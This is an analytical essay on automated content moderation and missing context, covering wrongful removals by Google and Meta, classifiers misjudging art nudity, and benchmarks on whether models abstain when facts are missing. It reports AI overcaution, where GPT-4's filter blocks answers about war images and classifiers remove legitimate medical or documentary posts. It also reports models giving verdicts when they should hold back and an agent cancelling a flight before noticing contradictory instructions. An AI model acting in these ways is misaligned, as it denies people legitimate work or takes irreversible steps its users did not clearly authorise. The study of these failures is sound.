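The Board took the 15 errors as a reason to guarantee human review of appeals against automated nudity decisions. Meta had declined to guarantee it because people already review most such appeals, except when the company is short of reviewers. If that is right, reviewers may have confirmed some of these removals. Those cases would have needed a more careful reading of the post, which human review doesn't guarantee.

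### Photographs for a doctor

The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) reports that in February 2021 a San Francisco father, whom it calls Mark, photographed his toddler's swollen genitals to keep track of the problem. His wife then called a nurse to arrange a video appointment, and the nurse told her to send photographs for the doctor to review beforehand. The doctor prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone had copied the pictures to Google's servers, where an AI system flagged them as possible child sexual abuse material. Google's process then required a human reviewer to check them. Google disabled Mark's account two days after he took the pictures.

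The deciding fact was that the pictures were for the child's medical care. The parents, the nurse and the doctor knew this, but the images didn't show it. Google's reviewers had no obvious way to learn it, because the family had sent the pictures through the health provider's own messaging system.

Mark then told Google about the infection in his appeal. Google refused to restore the account and gave no further explanation. The police, who had obtained his searches, messages, location history and photographs, concluded that no crime had occurred. Mark sent Google the police report, and Google refused again. In Houston, a father called Cassio had photographed his son at a paediatrician's request. He showed a detective his messages with the paediatrician, and the police cleared him, but he didn't get his account back either.

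Google received the missing fact twice in Mark's case, but the outcome didn't change. Google's head of child safety operations said that reviewers had seen no rash or redness in his pictures. The company had consulted paediatricians so that its reviewers could recognise medical conditions. With that advice, reviewers can confirm a medical purpose when the symptom is visible, but a parent may photograph a swelling that a reviewer doesn't recognise. Treating the absence of redness as evidence against Mark is close to removing images by default when they show no visible excuse.

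Google also pointed to an older video in Mark's account that showed a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark couldn't remember it but thought it sounded like a private family moment. The police had access to everything Google had on him and found no abuse. But they were deciding whether he had committed a crime, while Google was applying its own policies, so the police report didn't necessarily show whether he had broken those policies.

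In another case, Google's agents applied the rule in a way that made the user's explanation irrelevant. The NZ Herald reported that Jennifer Watkins, an Australian mother, lost her Google account after her seven-year-old son uploaded a video of his bottom. In her first appeal, she explained that her sons had made it as a joke. Google's agents replied that the video broke the rules even if the child had meant nothing by it. Google restored her account a day after a reporter asked about the case, and said it understood that the upload wasn't malicious.

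Dave Willner, who has worked on safety at several large technology companies, pointed out that paedophiles collect and share pictures that parents took innocently. That is a good reason to remove such a picture whatever the parent intended. It is a much weaker reason to close the parent's account or report them to the authorities, because those measures treat the parent as an offender. A judge may therefore need to know the parent's intent to choose a penalty, even when it can decide whether to remove the picture without knowing that.

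An image can be illegal even if the person who shared it meant no harm. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, cites a Facebook study of 150 accounts reported for alleged child abuse material. In 75 percent of them, people had shared the images for non-malicious reasons such as outrage or poor humour, so the image alone was a poor guide to the person's motive. EFF treats the figure as evidence that scanning is inaccurate, but it doesn't mean that three-quarters of the images were harmless.

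Google has since given users more opportunity to explain an image. Jasper (2022), in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*, announced that users would be able to submit documents from independent professionals or the police when they appeal. According to Google, a person now reviews all newly identified material before the company acts on it, and users can appeal twice, adding information the second time. The company may also issue a warning or restrict some of its products instead of closing the whole account. Users can now submit a doctor's letter, but Google's description doesn't include how often such evidence succeeds.

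### Two graphic videos from Iran

In February 2026 two Instagram users posted videos of badly injured and apparently dead people in Iran, where the authorities had violently put down protests the month before. Meta removed both videos. The captions were in Farsi and began with warnings about distressing scenes. One user said the video was from a Tehran hospital on 8 January and argued that nobody could dismiss what it showed as accidents. The other said the video was from the morgues of Mashhad and showed the true scale of what had happened on 9 January.

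Meta had already reversed itself when the Oversight Board published its decision on 1 September 2026. Meta gave two reasons. Its policy allows content that raises awareness, and both captions contained awareness-raising language. The videos also showed bodies in bags in a medical setting, and Meta lets adults see graphic medical videos behind a warning screen, so it applied the same restrictions to these videos.

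When they appealed to the Board, one user added that they were a journalist documenting a massacre, and the other that they wanted to help people find the bodies of relatives. Meta relied on neither statement in its explanation, because the captions had already made the purpose clear. The captions alone might not have been enough, though, since Meta also relied on the medical setting.

A judge could have read these captions correctly and still removed the videos. Meta acknowledges in the introduction to its policy that people share graphic content to expose human rights abuses. But the detailed rules ban videos of visible innards outside medical contexts, with no exception for raising awareness. Meta removes such videos by default and weighs the context only on escalation, after a case has moved up for closer assessment. The first judge therefore had no authority to use the relevant fact,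 even though it was in the post. A written exception could solve that problem, and the Board had already recommended one in an earlier case about a video from Sudan.

The delay mattered because, as the Board noted, much of the value of such footage comes in the hours and days after an event. The Iranian authorities had also cut off internet access on 8 January, so there were few other ways to learn what was happening.

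### When purpose was a distraction

The poster's purpose can attract attention even when the rule doesn't need it. The Oversight Board's *Graphic Content in Awareness-Raising Context* (2026) covers four posts that Meta removed and later restored. Three of the users gave the Board a reason for posting, which was news, education or evidence of torture. The other said only that the video was about an explosion in Mexico. Meta's reasons for restoring the posts were about what the images showed:

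- **A gas explosion in Mexico City:** the victims' burns were visible, but without the redness, blistering or weeping that Meta looks for.
- **A second video, apparently of the same explosion:** the picture darkened as the injuries came into focus, so viewers couldn't see them.
- **A wounded Ukrainian soldier:** a news organisation's video included an image of a slit throat. Meta lets adults see still images of this kind behind a warning screen.
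- **Peeling skin on a hand:** the video showed surface flesh without organs, bone or muscle.

The user who posted the hand video teaches dermatology, and the caption explained how to care for damaged skin. The teacher could have truthfully explained the video's purpose if a judge had asked, but a closer look at the hand would have settled the case sooner. A judge should check whether the picture breaks the rule before asking about intent.

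In a case from Gaza, by contrast, the purpose of a video made an uncertain visual detail unimportant. The Oversight Board (2024) reviewed Meta's removal of a video that showed the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa hospital, with a caption condemning the attack. According to CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, Meta rejected the user's appeal automatically because its classifiers had labeled the video as rule-breaking with high confidence. When Meta looked again, it couldn't establish whether the video showed internal organs. It concluded that the video should have stayed up behind a warning even if organs were visible, because it was shared to raise awareness.

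The classifiers assigned high confidence to a violation that Meta's later review could not confirm, which kept the appeal from reaching human reviewers. A better judge could have left the question about the organs open and still kept the video up, because the caption justified that decision whatever the answer was.

### The five questions of image verification

A caption can be false, so journalists check the origin of a picture themselves. Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych (2024), in *"Image, Tell me your story!"*, describe a framework that fact-checkers use for this. It consists of five questions:

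1. **Provenance:** has someone used the image before?
2. **Source:** who took or created it?
3. **Date:** when did they take it?
4. **Location:** where did they take it?
5. **Motivation:** why did they take it?

Provenance in this framework covers only earlier uses of the image. Fact-checkers usually begin with it because they can often answer the other questions from an earlier copy. They find copies with a reverse image search, which looks for matching pictures online. Image files can record when the photo was taken, but most social media platforms delete this information. Fact-checkers then look for landmarks and road signs, compare shadows with the angle of the sun, or check old weather records. They may also interview the photographer.

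One picture that people shared as an Indian plane evacuating Kabul in 2021 showed an American plane in the Philippines in 2013. Another, which supposedly showed the civil war in northern Ethiopia, came from a joint exercise of American and Ethiopian troops. Both captions gave a clear context, but each picture's date and location disproved it.

The fifth question is about the person who took the picture, whose motive can differ from the sharer's. An artist may make a harmless fake that someone else later uses to deceive people. A purpose exception usually depends on the sharer, so a judge can answer all five questions and still lack the fact it needs. *M4FC (2025)*, a later fact-checking dataset, uses separate prompts for why someone took the image and why the user shared it.

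The Iranian captions, as the Board describes them, gave a place, a date and a reason for sharing. They didn't state who had filmed the videos or whether the footage had appeared before. The Board's decision doesn't describe any check of the claimed place and date. Meta's allowance for raising awareness depended on what the captions expressed, so Meta could apply it without establishing these facts.

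The deciding fact about another video was its origin. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* is about a generated video from the 2025 war. The Board overturned Meta's decision to leave the post up without a "High Risk AI" label, according to its *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*. A caption about raising awareness would not have told viewers that the events in the video never took place. The person who generated the video knew this, and a provenance record attached to the file might have shown it too.

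Tonglet and colleagues also tested how well software could answer the five questions. They collected 1,676 images from fact-checking organisations in India, Kenya and South Sudan, searched the web for earlier copies, and gave GPT-4 each image with the text they found. The search found usable pages for 66.2 percent of the images known to have earlier copies. The researchers checked GPT-4's answers for 100 images by hand. Of these answers, 31.9 percent were at least partly correct and another 20.4 percent correctly reported that there wasn't enough information. The source of an image was the hardest to identify.

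GPT-4's content filter blocked 13.7 percent of the answers, mainly for images of conflict and violence. Such a filter is a serious problem for an AI judge of war footage because it makes the judge abstain when the evidence might be sufficient. GPT-4 is now old, and current models should do better on the questions that depend on reasoning, but they can't make up for missing evidence as easily. For example, if a witness uploads a new video from a hospital, there may be no earlier copy to find.

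### Syrian war footage on YouTube

The largest documented loss of war footage happened on YouTube. Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues found that at least 206,077 videos documenting rights violations had become unavailable on the site since 2011, in a 2019 report for EFF and the human rights groups Syrian Archive and WITNESS. Of these videos, 381 showed airstrikes on hospitals or other medical facilities.

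Some of the context was easy to find. The title of one lost video named the Syrian town of Tafas, its national hospital, the shelling and the date. YouTube also closed entire channels, including those of the Violation Documentation Center and the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, whose names are evidence of why they posted graphic videos.

The losses continued after the report. According to the Taipei Times (2020), Syrian Archive found in May 2020 that more than 350,000 videos had disappeared, compared with 200,000 a year earlier. The group keeps its own copies of the videos and runs a monthly script to check whether the originals are still online. The script can't identify who removed a video or why, and some owners may have deleted their own. Still, YouTube acknowledged that during the pandemic it was relying more on automated removal and taking down more content that might not break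 its rules.

Sometimes the only person who could have appealed a removal was dead. AFP's *Activists in race to save digital trace of Syria war* (2021) describes how automated software removed the YouTube channel of Al-Mutez Billah, a citizen-journalist, in 2017, three years after the Islamic State group executed him for documenting the war. YouTube couldn't restore the channel without him. Al Jaloud and colleagues point out that the same problem arises when an uploader is in prison or has lost access to email.

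If a judge asked Al-Mutez Billah for the missing fact, it would get no reply, and if it treated silence as a sign of guilt, it would remove his work. But his friends knew why he had filmed, and groups such as Syrian Archive could have vouched for similar channels. By 2021 Syrian Archive had helped restore more than 650,000 videos, although almost a quarter of its collection was still missing from YouTube. Platforms could save more of this material by accepting context from other people as well as the account holder.

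Nick Waters of Bellingcat, a group that investigates wars using public footage, told AFP that videos like these are good for establishing what happened, where and when, but less good for establishing why.

### Nudity in art

For a nude artwork, the deciding fact might be who made it, where they exhibited it or what they were trying to do. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tested how well classifiers did without this information. The researchers obtained 143 contemporary artworks that social media platforms had censored between 2016 and 2023. Almost 80 artists had given the images to Don't Delete Art, a group that campaigns against such removals.

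The researchers ran three publicly available classifiers on these works, on 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt and on 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit. They also built an alternative from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. The table shows the percentage of images that each system classified as unsafe.

| System | Censored art | WikiArt nudes | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
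| NudeNet | 34.7 | 8.0 | 95.8 |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9 | 35.8 | 94.7 |
| Private Detector | 21.5 | 7.4 | 72.2 |
| CLIP with ten phrases | 15.3 | 2.1 | 82.8 |

Private Detector flagged the least art of the three classifiers, but it missed more than a quarter of the pornography. It was more permissive about nudity in general and no better at recognising art. The three classifiers agreed on only 60 of the 143 censored works, of which they labelled 55 safe and five unsafe. They disagreed on the other 83, so the verdict on those works depended on which classifier a platform used.

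Riccio and colleagues then trained the classifiers further on WikiArt nudes and pornography. All three scored above 95 percent on new examples from those two collections, but they passed only about 60 percent of the censored art. The researchers concluded that visual information might not be enough to tell art from pornography.

Their CLIP system gives a reason to doubt this. CLIP turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, so that a picture's list is close to those of phrases that describe it. The researchers wrote five phrases for art, such as "Fine Art Nudity", and five for pornography, such as "Obscene Nudity". Each phrase counts toward its own category, and phrases closer to the picture count for more. The system passed 84.7 percent of the censored art.

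The ten phrases are the same for every picture and contain no artist's name, title or caption, so the system had no more information about an individual work than the three classifiers did. Its advantage must come from what CLIP had learned about pictures in general. The extra training may therefore have failed simply because WikiArt was a poor guide to contemporary work. About two-thirds of the censored works were photographs or photorealistic drawings.

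CLIP still missed 17.2 percent of the pornography, more than NudeNet or OpenNSFW2 did. The study also assumed that every artwork was safe. Some of the flags might be correct under a real policy, since Meta's examples of permitted art are photographs of paintings and sculptures.

### Newer tests with a stated purpose

Two tests from 2026 give models some of the context that the art classifiers lacked. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model changes its verdict when the policy changes and the image stays the same. For example, a medical policy may allow nudity in medical or educational contexts, while a family policy blocks all nudity. The test has 265 images and 28 policies. To get the correct verdicts, three models recorded facts about each image, such as exposed body parts or a medical setting, and a program applied the policies to those facts.

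The main score gives credit only when a model correctly handles a change of verdict on the same image. Out of 100, Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6, GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.8. A small model that the researchers trained on pairs of policies with opposite verdicts scored 72.1. The general models are no longer the newest, but the results show that a model can be given the relevant fact and still apply the wrong rule. In the breast cancer case, the classifier failed to detect the words. A model that fails this test may recognize the medical setting and still block the image.

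*AesCanvas* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge if a picture suits a stated purpose and audience, such as an exhibition, an advertisement or a commemoration. In one example, a model approved a mourning dress as festive evening wear because it looked elegant. Claude Opus 5 answered 91.69 percent of the 301 questions correctly, compared with 72.76 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Models built to assess the beauty of images all scored below 30 percent.

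These results are encouraging for a judge that knows why someone is showing a picture. Knowledge of art wasn't enough, but the best general model could usually combine the picture with its stated use. However, the researchers kept only questions with one correct answer that a model could work out from the evidence provided, so the test doesn't measure what a model does when nobody has stated the purpose.

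### Artists who intend the ambiguity

Some artists don't want their work to have a clear purpose. Riccio and colleagues explain that these artists use explicit or provocative elements to blur the line between art and pornography, so that viewers question their own ideas about nudity and sex. The researchers quote a dictionary definition that distinguishes pornography by its maker's intention to arouse erotic rather than aesthetic feelings, but an artist may intend to arouse both.

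Suppose a platform asks such an artist whether a photograph is meant to be erotic, and the artist replies that viewers should be unable to tell. The reply is honest and complete, so no evidence gap remains. But a rule that allows art and bans pornography still gives no verdict, because it works only if every picture is one or the other. This is a policy gap, and asking the artist more questions won't close it.

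An art historian couldn't settle the case, because scholars disagree about whether a work can be both art and pornography. If the judge deferred to an expert, its verdict would depend on which view that expert held. The platform has to decide for itself how to treat works that are both.

A platform could write a rule that depends on something easier to establish, such as the medium, the explicitness of the picture or the age of the audience. Bluesky's "nudity" label works in a similar way. According to *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), it covers fine art photography, life drawing, naturism and casual selfies, so a judge can apply it without finding out whether a picture is art. But a user who hides everything with the label to avoid the selfies also hides the life drawings.

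### What selected cases can't show about error rates

The 2025 breast cancer decision, the two Iranian videos and the four graphic posts together cover 21 removals, and Meta was wrong about all of them. The Oversight Board publishes this kind of short decision only after Meta has admitted a mistake, so these cases don't show that Meta is usually wrong about such posts.

The number of published errors is also a poor guide to the total. If a platform removes 100,000 pictures for nudity in a month and the Board overturns 15 of the removals, the true number of mistakes could be 15 or 50,000, because most users never appeal and the Board chooses among those who do. The New York Times found two fathers whom Google had wrongly flagged, in a year when Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material. Nobody can calculate an error rate from those numbers. The 143 artworks have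 the same limitation, because they reached the researchers only after a platform had censored them.

A random sample would give a better answer. If a platform checks 1,000 of its 100,000 removals and finds that 50 were wrong, the error rate is probably between 3.6 and 6.4 percent, or roughly 3,600 to 6,400 wrongful removals. In its 2021 decision, the Board recommended that Facebook continuously audit a representative sample of its automated removals. Four years later, it considered that Meta had not addressed the recommendation.

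The auditors could recognise a wrongly removed breast cancer post by reading it, but the removal of a surgeon's uncaptioned photograph would look correct to them. To measure how often it misjudges intent, the platform would have to ask a sample of users why they posted their pictures, or find out in some other way.

An audit of removals also misses harmful posts that the platform left up, as do appeals by people whose posts came down. Majumdar and colleagues looked for such posts on Bluesky. They took 1,000 posts without a moderation label that were most similar to labelled posts, and human annotators judged 34.6 percent of them harmful. The annotators also judged 16.3 percent of a sample of labelled posts safe. Neither sample represents the whole site because of how the researchers selected it. In their random sample of 1,000 posts, only 2.7 percent were harmful, and Bluesky's system found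 12 percent of those.

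## Can models tell when the context is insufficient?

An AI judge can defer or ask in the right cases only if it recognises that a fact is missing. It should rule on the Brazilian breast cancer post, which stated its purpose, and hold back on similar photographs without text. Most models that researchers have tested are bad at telling such cases apart, and several of the most capable ones far too often rule when they should hold back.

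### A test built from platform rules

The most direct test with images is RuleSafe-VL, by Lu and colleagues. They filtered and merged 186 statements from platform policies into 24, then split those into 93 *atomic rules*, each a single condition to check against a post. Of the 93 rules, 37 concern what the post shows, 24 the setting in which people see it, and 32 the purpose of sharing it.

The atomic rules are the points of a graph, and 92 links show how one rule affects another. Most links are the overrides, gates and thresholds described earlier. The other 24 connect *independent* rules, which apply together without changing each other. In 30 of the 31 overrides, a rule about purpose cancels a rule about content, as when medical teaching lifts a ban on nudity. A post activates the rules whose conditions it meets, and those rules determine whether it is decidable.

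The test contains 2,166 posts, each with a picture and some text, about nudity, dangerous behaviour or injuries. There are 918 decidable posts and 1,248 underdetermined ones. The researchers created the underdetermined posts by choosing combinations of rules whose outcome depends on audience or purpose, then looking for pictures to match. The high share of underdetermined posts therefore reflects the test's design, not how often real posts lack context.

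Models have four tasks:

1. Find the atomic rules that a post activates.
2. Identify the links between the rules in a policy.
3. Say whether a post is decidable or underdetermined.
4. Given an underdetermined post with an audience and a purpose, say whether it complies with the policy.

To label the posts, GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 each judged every post twice. Experts reviewed the 1,161 posts on which the four answers differed, and revised or resolved 440 of them. They audited only a random 300 of the posts on which all four answers agreed. By the published counts, the final labels of roughly 800 posts, over a third of the test, therefore rest mainly on agreement between the two models. If both models tend to overlook missing context, some posts that lack enough context may be labeled "decidable".

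### Scores close to guessing

The third task matters most for abstaining. The table gives each model's macro-F1 and the share of each kind of post it recognised, averaged over the three subjects.

| Judge | Macro-F1 | Decidable posts recognised | Underdetermined posts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 88.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 64.5 | 53% | 78% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60.1 | 36% | 91% |
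| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.6 | 77% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.7 | 81% | 25% |
| Gemini-3.1 | 38.6 | 91% | 8% |

The paper gives no baseline for these scores, but its counts are enough to calculate one. A judge that always answered "underdetermined" would identify all 1,248 underdetermined posts and be correct 57.6 percent of the time. Its F1 would be 73.1 for the underdetermined class and 0 for the decidable class, for a macro-F1 of about 36.6. However, the recognition rates imply that the researchers scored the models on equal numbers of each class. On such a sample, always giving the same answer would produce a macro-F1 of 33.3, and flipping a coin would produce about 50.

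Gemini-3.1 therefore did little better than a judge that always gives the same answer, and GPT-5.4 did little better than random guessing. A small open model scored highest among the models. The task is hard but feasible, since two experts who labelled 450 posts under the same instructions did far better than any model.

Giving the models more help with the rules made little difference. When Lu and colleagues added the atomic rules and their links to the prompt, InternVL gained the most, at 5.5 points, while GPT-5.4 lost 3.8. Telling models to check the conditions separately and consider how they interact raised Gemini's score by 2.2 points and lowered Claude's by 4.4.

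The first two tasks also suggest that identifying the rules is not enough to detect missing context. Gemini was the best model at identifying links between rules, with a macro-F1 of 64.8 against 86.7 for the experts, yet it almost never detected that a post lacked context. LLaVAGuard-7B, a model trained for safety work, has a different weakness. It scored 83.7 on recognising rules about content, the best of any model, but only 35.9 on rules about purpose and 4.7 on the links. A judge like that would detect the nudity in the torso picture but miss why purpose matters.

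### Whether frontier models force decisions

Lu and colleagues suggest that stronger models may "force decisions" when they should preserve uncertainty. Their main evidence comes from grouping posts by whether the text alone, the picture alone, or the two together are enough to decide. On posts where none of these was enough, GPT-5.4 scored 10.6 percent and Claude 7.4 percent, compared with 55.3 percent for InternVL.

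This breakdown supports the claim less well than it seems to. A model that forces decisions should do very well where all three kinds of evidence are sufficient, but GPT-5.4 scored only 16.2 percent there and Claude 8.2 percent. These figures can't be ordinary accuracy on complete posts, because both models recognised more than three-quarters of the decidable ones. Neither the main text nor the appendix defines the measure. Most likely, a model had to answer correctly with the text alone, with the picture alone and with both, so a mistake at any of the three steps could lower its score.

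The recognition rates in the appendix are better evidence, and they do support the claim. GPT-5.4 missed about three-quarters of the underdetermined posts, and Gemini missed more than nine in ten. But InternVL made the opposite error and treated almost two-thirds of the decidable posts as underdetermined. A platform that used InternVL would fill its review queue with posts it could have settled.

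The test prompt may partly explain the models' tendency to decide. It instructed them not to assume missing context, but also not to answer "underdetermined" just because some information could theoretically be missing. A model might give too much weight to the second instruction.

Meta's nudity rule and RuleSafe-VL differ on posts that give no purpose. Under Meta's rule, an unexplained picture stays banned, so a model that labels the uncaptioned torso decidable may be applying that default. RuleSafe-VL treats such a post as undecided, and its fourth task can later supply a purpose, including "none". The experts had little trouble with this convention, but a platform with a firm default would count some of the models' errors as correct answers.

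The models seem to be better at judging whether text gives them enough context than whether a picture does. GPT-5.4 scored 68.0 on this task when it received only the text and 39.3 when it received only the picture. The correct answers also differ between the two conditions, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is still a bad sign for a judge that has to assess an image without a caption.

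### When the missing context arrives

In the fourth task, the model is given the audience (general or child-oriented) and the purpose (medical, educational, public safety or none). Claude had the highest macro-F1 for single verdicts, at 67.1. A stricter score counts a post only if the model gives the right verdict under every context supplied for it. No model did this for more than 35.4 percent of posts, while the experts did it for 84.2 percent. For a pair of contexts, coin flips would get both verdicts right 25 percent of the time.

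The models made different kinds of errors. InternVL was right in 99.5 percent of the contexts where the post broke the rules but in only 22.4 percent of those where it complied, so it banned most posts whatever their purpose. GPT-5.4 was more balanced, at 69.2 and 59.0 percent. When the purpose was medical, GPT-5.4 and Claude were both right less than half the time, but this result is uncertain because only 37 of the 2,194 contexts were medical.

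These errors also limit one way to detect a missing fact. A judge could list several possible purposes for the torso picture, give a verdict for each and abstain if the verdicts differ. ClarifyDelphi chose its questions in a similar way. But a judge that bans the picture under every purpose would give the same verdict each time and wrongly conclude that the purpose doesn't matter.

### Unanswerable questions and reasoning training

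There is much more research on missing information in text. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of six kinds:

- **Unknown answer:** nobody has established the answer.
- **False premise:** the question assumes something untrue.
- **Stale information:** the answer may have changed since the model's training.
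- **Subjective question:** the answer depends on personal views or experience.
- **Underspecified context:** the background lacks a necessary detail.
- **Underspecified intent:** it is unclear what the user is asking.

One example is a question about how much prednisone to give a dog, which includes the dose per kilogram but not her weight. The torso picture is most like the questions with underspecified context, because one more fact would settle it. The last category covers unclear questions, not uncertainty about why someone posted something.

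The study tested 20 models that are now old, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Larger Llama models abstained no better than smaller ones. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced appropriate abstention by 24 percent on average. It did so even on maths and science questions, some of which the researchers had made unanswerable by deleting everything before the final sentence.

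Letting s1.1 reason for longer made its answers to maths and science questions more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The written reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out. The researchers suspect that training rewards definite answers too strongly. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, although the researchers don't think it fixes the underlying problem.

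More recent open models have the same weakness. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared seven reasoning models with 83 people. Every model recognised unanswerable questions less reliably than the people did, even though the prompt said that information might be missing. The models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept reasoning anyway. So a judge may detect that a caption is missing and still give a verdict, though training can make this less common.

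### Newer models

Commercial models from late 2025 also answered too often. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2 abstained on 67.9 percent of unanswerable maths word problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 each abstained on 62.3 percent. None of the three abstained on a problem that had an answer. In this test, an abstention was therefore a reliable sign of a missing fact, but an answer did not reliably mean that the facts were complete.

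*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for both kinds of error together, which is fairer than testing for only one. It gave AI agents 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by a single change, such as a missing detail, and the agent should carry out one and refuse or ask about the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent of pairs right, and 13 models got fewer than half. A model's ability to do the tasks was largely unrelated to its ability to recognize when to stop. *Abstain-R1* (2026) similarly found that stronger reasoning models are not consistently better at handling unanswerable questions.

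Some agents did stop, but too late. One cancelled a flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A moderation judge would make the same mistake if it removed a picture before reporting that it was unsure.

The most recent results come from *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), which gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct option was on the list, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2 percent of questions and ChatGPT Astra on 63.0 percent. When the researchers replaced the correct option with a wrong one, so that abstaining became the right response, abstention rose by only about 5 percentage points on average. The two largest rises, 11.1 points for ChatGPT Astra and 10.8 for Claude Fable 5.1, were the only statistically significant ones.

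How often a model abstains is therefore weak evidence of whether it has recognised a gap. A cautious model could abstain on the surgeon's uncaptioned picture for the same reason it abstains on a fully explained one. However, the newest models may do better on the torso picture than these results suggest, because noticing that the right option is absent requires knowledge of Arctic science, whereas noticing that a post has no caption takes no specialist knowledge.

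### Patterns of agreement among model reviewers

If a model can't reliably report that a fact is missing, a platform might look for indirect signs. In the hate-speech test described earlier, Wawer and Chudziak compared the reasons and verdicts of five copies of one model, each with a different prompt. They converted each written justification into a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were. Verdicts counted as the same if at least four of the five copies agreed. This gives four patterns:

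| Reasons | Verdicts | Items | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Same | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Same | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Different | 127 | 0.81 |
| Different | Different | 635 | 0.73 |

People disagreed most about items that received similar reasons but different verdicts, a pattern the researchers treat as a possible sign of clashing values. The method found disputed items somewhat better than counting votes did, but this advantage disappeared when all five copies had the same prompt.

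On this account, missing context is one possible cause when the copies give different reasons and different verdicts. But ambiguity or noise could equally produce that pattern, which appeared in almost two-thirds of the items. One item that drew similar reasons but different verdicts complained that "these people" were destroying everything "we" had built. The copies might have disagreed because they valued free expression differently or because nobody knew who "these people" were, and the method can't distinguish between the two.

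The method could miss the torso picture, because all five copies might agree to remove it for the same reason, like the annotators in the earlier example. When the copies reach the same verdict for similar reasons, the researchers consider the item a candidate for an automatic decision. But people disagreed more about those items than about items where the copies reached the same verdict for different reasons. With only 41 items, this may be chance.

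### Disagreement and the cost of a mistake

*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* separates two things that a confidence score might measure: whether people would disagree about a post, and whether the automatic verdict is likely to be harmful. The study used a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. For each of 142,658 online comments, the model estimated the probability that the comment was toxic and answered further yes-or-no questions, including six about kinds of toxicity such as threats and insults.

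The first signal is the model's uncertainty about its main answer. If *p* is the probability it gives that the comment is toxic, this uncertainty is 1 − |2*p* − 1|, which is highest when *p* is one-half. The second signal is the model's average uncertainty across the six narrower questions. The researcher tested how well each signal picked out the quarter of comments that divided human raters most. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, uncertainty about the main answer scored 0.46 and average uncertainty across the narrower questions scored 0.75.

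The ranking reversed when the goal was to reduce the penalty for mistakes. The study set the penalty at 5 for leaving up a toxic comment, 1 for a wrong removal and 0.5 for a review. Averaged over different numbers of reviews, the penalty was 0.504 when cases were chosen by doubt about the main answer, 0.542 when they were chosen using the narrower questions, and 0.546 when they were chosen at random. If raters split evenly on a comment, removing it has an expected penalty of 0.5, the same as a review, so sending the most disputed comments to people doesn't lower the expected penalty.

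The main answer's success at this was partly luck. The model overestimated toxicity, so when it predicted 50 percent, only about 24 percent of raters called the comment toxic. That happened to be near the point where removing a comment has a lower expected loss than leaving it up. A platform with accurate probabilities should instead send the cases where its best automatic verdict has the highest expected loss, as in the earlier calculations. The advantage of the narrower questions is also fragile, and it disappeared on a second collection of comments about hate speech.

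Neither signal detects a missing fact. The study couldn't test for missing context because the comments have no labels for it, but the torso picture shows how both signals might fail. A model could have high confidence that the picture shows a nipple, a wound and no sexual act, and therefore little uncertainty on any narrow question about the content. An accurate estimate of the expected cost could still send the picture to a reviewer, but it wouldn't distinguish a picture with a missing caption from a blurred photograph with the same chance of breaking the rules.

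The narrower questions can reveal the missing fact only if one of them covers it, for example whether the post states why someone shared the picture. Some moderation models can return a code for inconclusive evidence, which covers missing facts in general. Using that code correctly depends on the same judgement as the third task in RuleSafe-VL, where GPT-5.4 recognised only a quarter of the underdetermined posts.

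## Do judges use added context, and can they trust it?

Suppose a judge notices that the torso picture lacks an explanation and asks for one, and a surgeon replies that the picture shows students how such a wound heals. The reply helps only if the judge changes its verdict when the policy requires a change, and if such replies are true often enough to be trusted.

### New facts and new rules

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 13 AI judges changed their verdicts when given new facts and new rules. The judges read only text, and they included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three models built for safety work.

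To test judges on new facts, the researchers used 194 English prompts, each with a term or event from after July 2024, close to when many of the judges' training data ends. For example, sports fans tell players who perform badly to "learn Chinese", suggesting that they will end up playing in China. Annotators wrote the prompts so that a judge would need to know the new term to tell whether a prompt was safe.

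A correct explanation of the term raised the judges' F1 score by 0.06 on average, or about a tenth. GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. Some judges' training data probably included some of the terms, so the average may understate how much a new fact helps. In a second collection of 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, explanations of regional terms brought no consistent benefit, probably because most judges already understood them. Judges changed their verdicts more often on prompts with rarer words. In an earlier version of the study, judges also received worked examples and kept most of their verdicts whether or not the examples were correct.

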